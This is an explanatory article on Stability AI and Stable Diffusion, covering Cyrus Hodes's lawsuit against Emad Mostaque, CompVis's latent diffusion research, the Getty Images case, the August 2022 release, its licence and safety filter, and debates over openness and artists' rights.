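Hodes sued Mostaque and both corporations in federal court in San Francisco on 13 July 2023, asking for his shares back or their value. A company spokesperson said the suit was "without merit" (Mollman, 2023, *Stability AI cofounder sold stake now worth over $500 million for $100*). That October, Stability AI asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that Hodes had "a clear case of seller's remorse" (Law360, 2023, *Hodes v. Mostaque et al*). It is unclear how the California case ended. In January 2024, Hodes filed a new suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, and the litigation has continued there as case 2024-0015-JTL.

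Lexis Legal News summarised the briefs both sides filed that spring. The defendants argued that Hodes had demanded to leave, had started the sale himself and now wanted a "windfall" from the company's later success. They said that he had received his shares as a contractor, that they had no duty to tell him the company's plans, and that he had every opportunity to find out about the image work. They also said he had no facts to show that Mostaque was lying, rather than describing real plans, when he mentioned climate change and EleutherAI. Hodes answered that the statements were "concrete lies" and that he had relied on them because he could see so little of the business.

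The argument that Hodes started the sale is a good one for October 2021. He had asked to leave more than two months before Mostaque's message about climate, so that message can't be why he first wanted to go, though the truth might have persuaded him to stay. The argument is weaker for May 2022, when Mostaque wrote first and said the matter needed to be "actioned". Mostaque could reply that he was only finishing the exit Hodes had requested.

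In September 2024 the Delaware court let Hodes's main claims of fraud, negligent misrepresentation and breach of fiduciary duty go ahead. Hodes says that Mostaque, as controlling shareholder, owed him a fiduciary duty of loyalty and honesty. The court dismissed two other claims, for unjust enrichment and for the value of Hodes's work, and removed the British corporation from the case for lack of jurisdiction. At that stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts would support a claim if true, so the ruling did not decide whether Mostaque had deceived anyone.

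The two sides have since been exchanging evidence. Hodes alleged in 2023 that Mostaque might have deleted his WhatsApp messages after learning of a possible lawsuit, an allegation Mostaque disputes. In July 2025 the company handed over more than 47,000 documents. Mostaque then tried to take back seventeen text exchanges with Qureshi, arguing that the law protects confidential conversations between spouses. The lawyers settled most of these disputes and left five exchanges for the judge, Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, to decide.

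On 15 June 2026, in *Opinion Addressing Spousal Communications Privilege*, Laster (2026) ordered Mostaque to produce parts of one exchange, in which he and his wife had discussed employees as any two executives might. Mostaque was allowed to withhold the rest. Laster wrote that he was making no formal findings of fact. As of that decision, no court had ruled on whether Mostaque cheated his co-founder.

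## Who made Stable Diffusion, and what did Stability AI contribute?

Stable Diffusion began in a German university laboratory. In December 2021, five researchers published the method behind it, latent diffusion. Four of them, Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann, Dominik Lorenz and Björn Ommer, belonged to CompVis, Ommer's computer-vision group, first at Heidelberg and then at LMU Munich. The fifth, Patrick Esser, worked with Runway, a start-up that makes creative software.

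### Latent diffusion

Diffusion models could already make excellent pictures in 2021, but they were slow and expensive because they worked on every pixel. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, wrote that training the most powerful ones often took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a common research chip. Much of that effort was wasted, they argued, because most of the data in a digital picture describes detail that people barely notice. Their solution was to compress the picture first:

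1. An encoder shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, that keeps the content and drops the finest detail.
2. The program adds random noise to the latent, and a second network learns to predict that noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.
3. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers. The network consults them through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on the relevant words.
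4. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise in the compressed space and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the result into a full-size image in a single pass.

Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of eight. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 786,432 numbers. Its latent measures 64 by 64 with four values at each point, so it contains 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many.

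The time saved is smaller than that. When the researchers used a milder compression to fill in missing parts of pictures, their model ran at least 2.7 times as fast as one that worked on pixels, and the results were better. Compressing by a factor of 32 lost too much information, and factors between 4 and 16 gave the best balance.

They also trained a text-to-image model on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. The model scored close to GLIDE, an OpenAI model about four times its size, on a standard test of image quality. CompVis put the code and weights online the day after the paper appeared. The researchers thanked two German public funders, one of which was supporting a project on safe AI for self-driving cars.

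### Training the model

Much of the evidence about Stability AI's part comes from a lawsuit that Getty Images, a photo agency, brought against Stability AI Ltd in London in January 2023 for using its pictures in training. The High Court of Justice summarised Mostaque's written evidence in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023). Mostaque said that Rombach first contacted him in late May 2022. He then gave Rombach and Esser access to the company's cluster of Amazon chips to develop their method further.

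The company was already supporting another text-to-image project. Katherine Crowson, the artist behind some of the free notebooks, had been training her own model on the cluster since December 2021 and became an employee in March 2022.

For training data, Rombach and Esser used parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of pictures with their captions. LAION had published it in March 2022, with some computing support from Stability AI. In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the two researchers described training first on small pictures and then on larger ones, before concentrating on those that another program had scored as attractive and unlikely to carry a watermark. They didn't have to train a text encoder, because OpenAI had already published CLIP.

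Rombach and Esser reported using 256 A100 chips for a total of 150,000 chip-hours, which is about 24 days if all the chips ran continuously. At $4 an hour per chip, that would cost $600,000, the figure Mostaque gave. A large customer might well have paid less per hour. The figure covers only this training, not the earlier research, the making of CLIP or wages.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, from 10 August 2022, gave a larger number, describing training over the previous month on "our 4,000 A100 Ezra-1 AI ultracluster". The two descriptions are compatible if the researchers used 256 of the 4,000 chips. All 4,000 would have completed 150,000 chip-hours in less than two days. Readers could easily have taken the announcement to mean that the model needed a machine about sixteen times larger than it did.

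| Contributor | Part in the first release |
|---|---|
| CompVis | Developed latent diffusion with Esser; Rombach co-led the new model; published the code and weights |
| Runway | Esser, who co-led the new model |
| LAION | Lists of images and captions |
| Stability AI | Compute, support for LAION, the public test, publicity and a paid web service |
| OpenAI | The CLIP text encoder, already public |
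| Hugging Face | Hosting for the weights, and help with the legal and safety work |

Stability AI may also have contributed some technical ideas. In its announcement, the company credited "insights" from Crowson's models and support from EleutherAI and its own AI team. Rombach and Esser named only themselves as developers in the model card. In *README from CompVis/stable-diffusion*, the introduction to its published code, CompVis described the company's help as a "generous compute donation".

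### What Mostaque told the court

Mostaque's evidence to the court about dates conflicted with what he said in a January 2023 podcast. In the podcast, he appeared to put his first contact with Rombach in February 2022, three months earlier than in his court statement. He also told the court that nobody at the company had worked on image models in 2021, but in the podcast he spoke of starting on "all the types of AI", including images, about fourteen months earlier.

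Mostaque's defence against Hodes caused another problem because it differed from what he said in London. In the California case, he and the company said that he had shared AI images with Hodes from as early as May 2021, and called this work "Stability AI's generative imaging experiments". In London he said that he had posted AI images in a personal capacity. Each version helped him in the case where he used it. It would be harder for Hodes to argue that Mostaque had hidden the work if the company had openly experimented in 2021. Getty was trying to show that some of the work took place in Britain, so early development by Mostaque, who lived in London, could have helped its case.

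Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote in December 2023 that the inconsistencies cast "doubt over the credibility of his statements generally". She was deciding only whether Getty's claims could go to trial. She also said some of the evidence strongly supported Stability AI's position, according to The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI to go to trial*. A company spokesperson told the publication that "Stable Diffusion was not trained in the UK" and that the company expected to be vindicated.

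The conflicting dates matter less for the question of who invented the method, because February and May 2022 both fall after the paper. Late May also fits the training figures, since 24 days of training fit easily between then and August. Getty's technical expert thought a model like this would normally need at least nine months of development before its final training. CompVis's work on latent diffusion could account for most of that time without any secret programme at Stability AI.

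### What the trial judge found

Smith discussed the model's origin again in the High Court of Justice's judgment after the trial, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty wanted to hold Stability AI responsible for the copies of version 1 that people had downloaded from CompVis's pages, so Stability AI had a reason to play down its role. It argued that its investment was speculative and had brought it only goodwill.

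Getty relied on messages in which Mostaque sounded like the model's owner. On 21 June 2022, he asked a potential backer to support "our cutting edge open image model". A week later, he told Amazon that the "CompVis team" was "part of team stability now" and called the new model "a pretty simple variant of latent diffusion". The second email supports Getty's argument about control but also shows that Mostaque knew how much of the design came from the researchers.

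Smith concluded that the parties had collaborated, and that "we" and "our" were natural words for collaborators to use. She described Stability AI as the commercial arm, which funded the work, took some part in it and publicised the launch. In her account, CompVis was the research and development arm and published the results itself. She found no basis for holding the company directly responsible for developing version 1 or for publishing it on CompVis's pages.

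Her findings are the best independent account of the collaboration, but they don't measure each party's technical contribution, because she had few witnesses on this point and was deciding a question of legal liability. She took an internal chat from February 2023 as a sign that the company had done more than pay for chips, though the chat didn't show how much more.

She also did not decide where the training took place. Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that claim. Rombach and Esser's model card gives the location as Amazon's "US-east" region. Getty lost most of the case, and an appeal is pending, according to the case summary *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

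### The dispute over credit

Ommer complained to Forbes in 2023 about publicity as well as timing. He said a company with a huge press department can "rebrand history in your interest". PetaPixel wrote that Mostaque had put out press releases that did not mention how the program was created.

That is wrong about the first announcement. On 10 August 2022 Stability AI wrote that Esser and Rombach had led the project, named their institutions and linked to CompVis's pages. Twelve days later, when many more people were paying attention, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* also linked to the CompVis pages and thanked engineers at Hugging Face and the cloud company CoreWeave, but it did not name the researchers, LMU or Runway.

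Much of the credit shifted to Stability AI, beginning almost at once. A week after the release, the programmer Simon Willison described the model as "released to the public by Stability.ai" in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), although the weights were on a CompVis page. The name probably contributed. On 8 August an engineer at Hugging Face, Apolinário Passos, had warned in a group chat that "Stable Diffusion" was becoming a Stability AI brand. He worried that the public would blame the company's service for offensive pictures made with the open version. He suggested giving the academic model a different name, but the name stayed.

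Ommer gave Stability AI more credit in 2022. MCML's *Revolutionizing Image Generation by AI* (2022), a university news item from 1 September, credited his group with the underlying algorithm. In the original LMU article, which Smith quoted, he said that the extra computing power and training examples had turned "our AI model into one of the most powerful image synthesis algorithms". He thus acknowledged that Stability AI's help had made a large difference to the result, though the company had no part in the invention.

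In his reply to Forbes, Mostaque also pointed out that three of the paper's five authors had since joined the company. All but Ommer eventually did. But hiring them later didn't make their earlier work the company's. Rombach became an employee only in autumn 2022, after the release, and the version 1 licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners.

Turing Post credits Mostaque with noticing the potential of latent diffusion. Mostaque says Rombach approached him, so he may not have discovered it himself, but he did agree to pay for a large training run before the model was proven. Stability AI has a much stronger claim to having made version 2.0, released in November 2022. Rombach worked there by then, the team trained the model from scratch, and the licence named the company as a copyright owner.

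### The release in August 2022

The first public test took place on Discord, a chat service, in early August. On 10 August Stability AI announced that researchers could apply for the weights, and about 1,000 received access, ActuIA reported. Anyone could download them from 22 August, the same day the company promoted DreamStudio, a website where people could use the model without installing it.

The model could run on a good home graphics card. Stability AI said on 10 August that it needed under 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, and by 22 August the company had reduced this to 6.9. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 ran only on OpenAI's own computers. Willison wrote that with Stable Diffusion "they released the whole thing".

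The early usage figures come from the company and are hard to check. In its first announcement, Stability AI claimed that more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. That is an average of up to 170 each, which is high but possible if keen users asked for several pictures at a time. On 17 October, the day the company announced its funding round, TechCrunch quoted Mostaque as saying that DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images. If they made all of these after 22 August, they made about three million a day, nearly twice the rate during the test. But each user made only about 113 images on average over those eight weeks, so many people probably tried the site and left. The company also counted more than 200,000 downloads of the open version.

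### The licence and the filter

In July, Mostaque had told colleagues that Esser and Rombach wanted to use the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit how people use the software. The final licence, called CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, allowed commercial use but prohibited certain harmful uses. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the same terms. Stability AI called the model open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because open-source licences don't prohibit particular uses.

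Rombach and Esser wrote in the model card that they intended the model for research only, a narrower use than the licence allowed. They listed impersonation, disinformation and sexual content without consent as misuse. They also warned that the training data contained adult material, which made the model unfit for products without further safeguards. Stability AI was already offering the model in a product, DreamStudio. As a safeguard, DreamStudio restricted sexual and violent prompts, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022).

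The downloadable version did not restrict prompts, but it came with a safety classifier, a program that checked finished pictures and removed those it flagged as unsuitable. The company said users could "readily" adjust the classifier's settings. Because the classifier ran on the user's own computer, anyone with a little programming knowledge could also remove it. The licence prohibited harmful uses, but it was difficult to enforce because nobody could see what people were making at home.

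### The argument over openness

Mostaque's case for open release was partly about access and partly about power. In the August announcement he said that open models would help "billions to be more creative, happy and communicative". He also presented Stability AI as an alternative to companies such as OpenAI that kept their models private, and was still making this argument the following January in an interview with Smith (2023), *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*.

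He was right about access. *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images* (2022), an article on the blog Waxy, reports that within about a week, Midjourney and another image service, NightCafe, had built the model into their own products. The argument about power is less convincing. People could now run and alter a strong model at home, but training a new one still took hundreds of expensive chips, and a well-known university group had needed a company's help to do it.

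Before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published on 18 August, described controversy among AI researchers over a powerful system that had no filters against fake pictures of public figures. The inventors, Rombach and colleagues, had already written in their 2021 paper that cheaper image generation would make misinformation easier to produce, and that manipulated images harmed women in particular.

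Stability AI answered that users were responsible for acting ethically and legally. It pointed to the licence and the filter, asked the public to help improve the filter, and promised more tools to reduce harm. This answer was reasonable for users who meant to follow the rules, but it did little for someone whose face appeared in a sexual image, because whoever made the image could remove the filter and ignore the licence.

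Artists objected that the developers had used their work without asking. The project's openness helped its critics because anyone could search LAION's lists, whereas OpenAI had not released DALL-E 2's training data. In a sample of 12 million of the listed images, about 47% came from 100 web domains, and the sources included the art site DeviantArt. In the Getty case, Stability AI accepted that at least some of the training pictures came from Getty's websites.

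The company gave its fullest defence in testimony to the US Congress the following May. Stability AI (2023) argued that training was "transformative" and protected by fair use, an exception in American copyright law. It added that the datasets were collected in line with robots.txt, a file that a website's owner can use to refuse automated copying. But artists who posted pictures on someone else's site had no direct control over that file.

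Stability AI soon made some decisions that were closer to what its critics wanted. It filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2.0, which Mostaque confirmed, according to a profile by Mercury, a financial company for start-ups. Users also found it harder to imitate particular artists, possibly because the new model used a different text encoder. Some of Mostaque's supporters then complained that Stability AI was behaving like the closed companies he had criticised.
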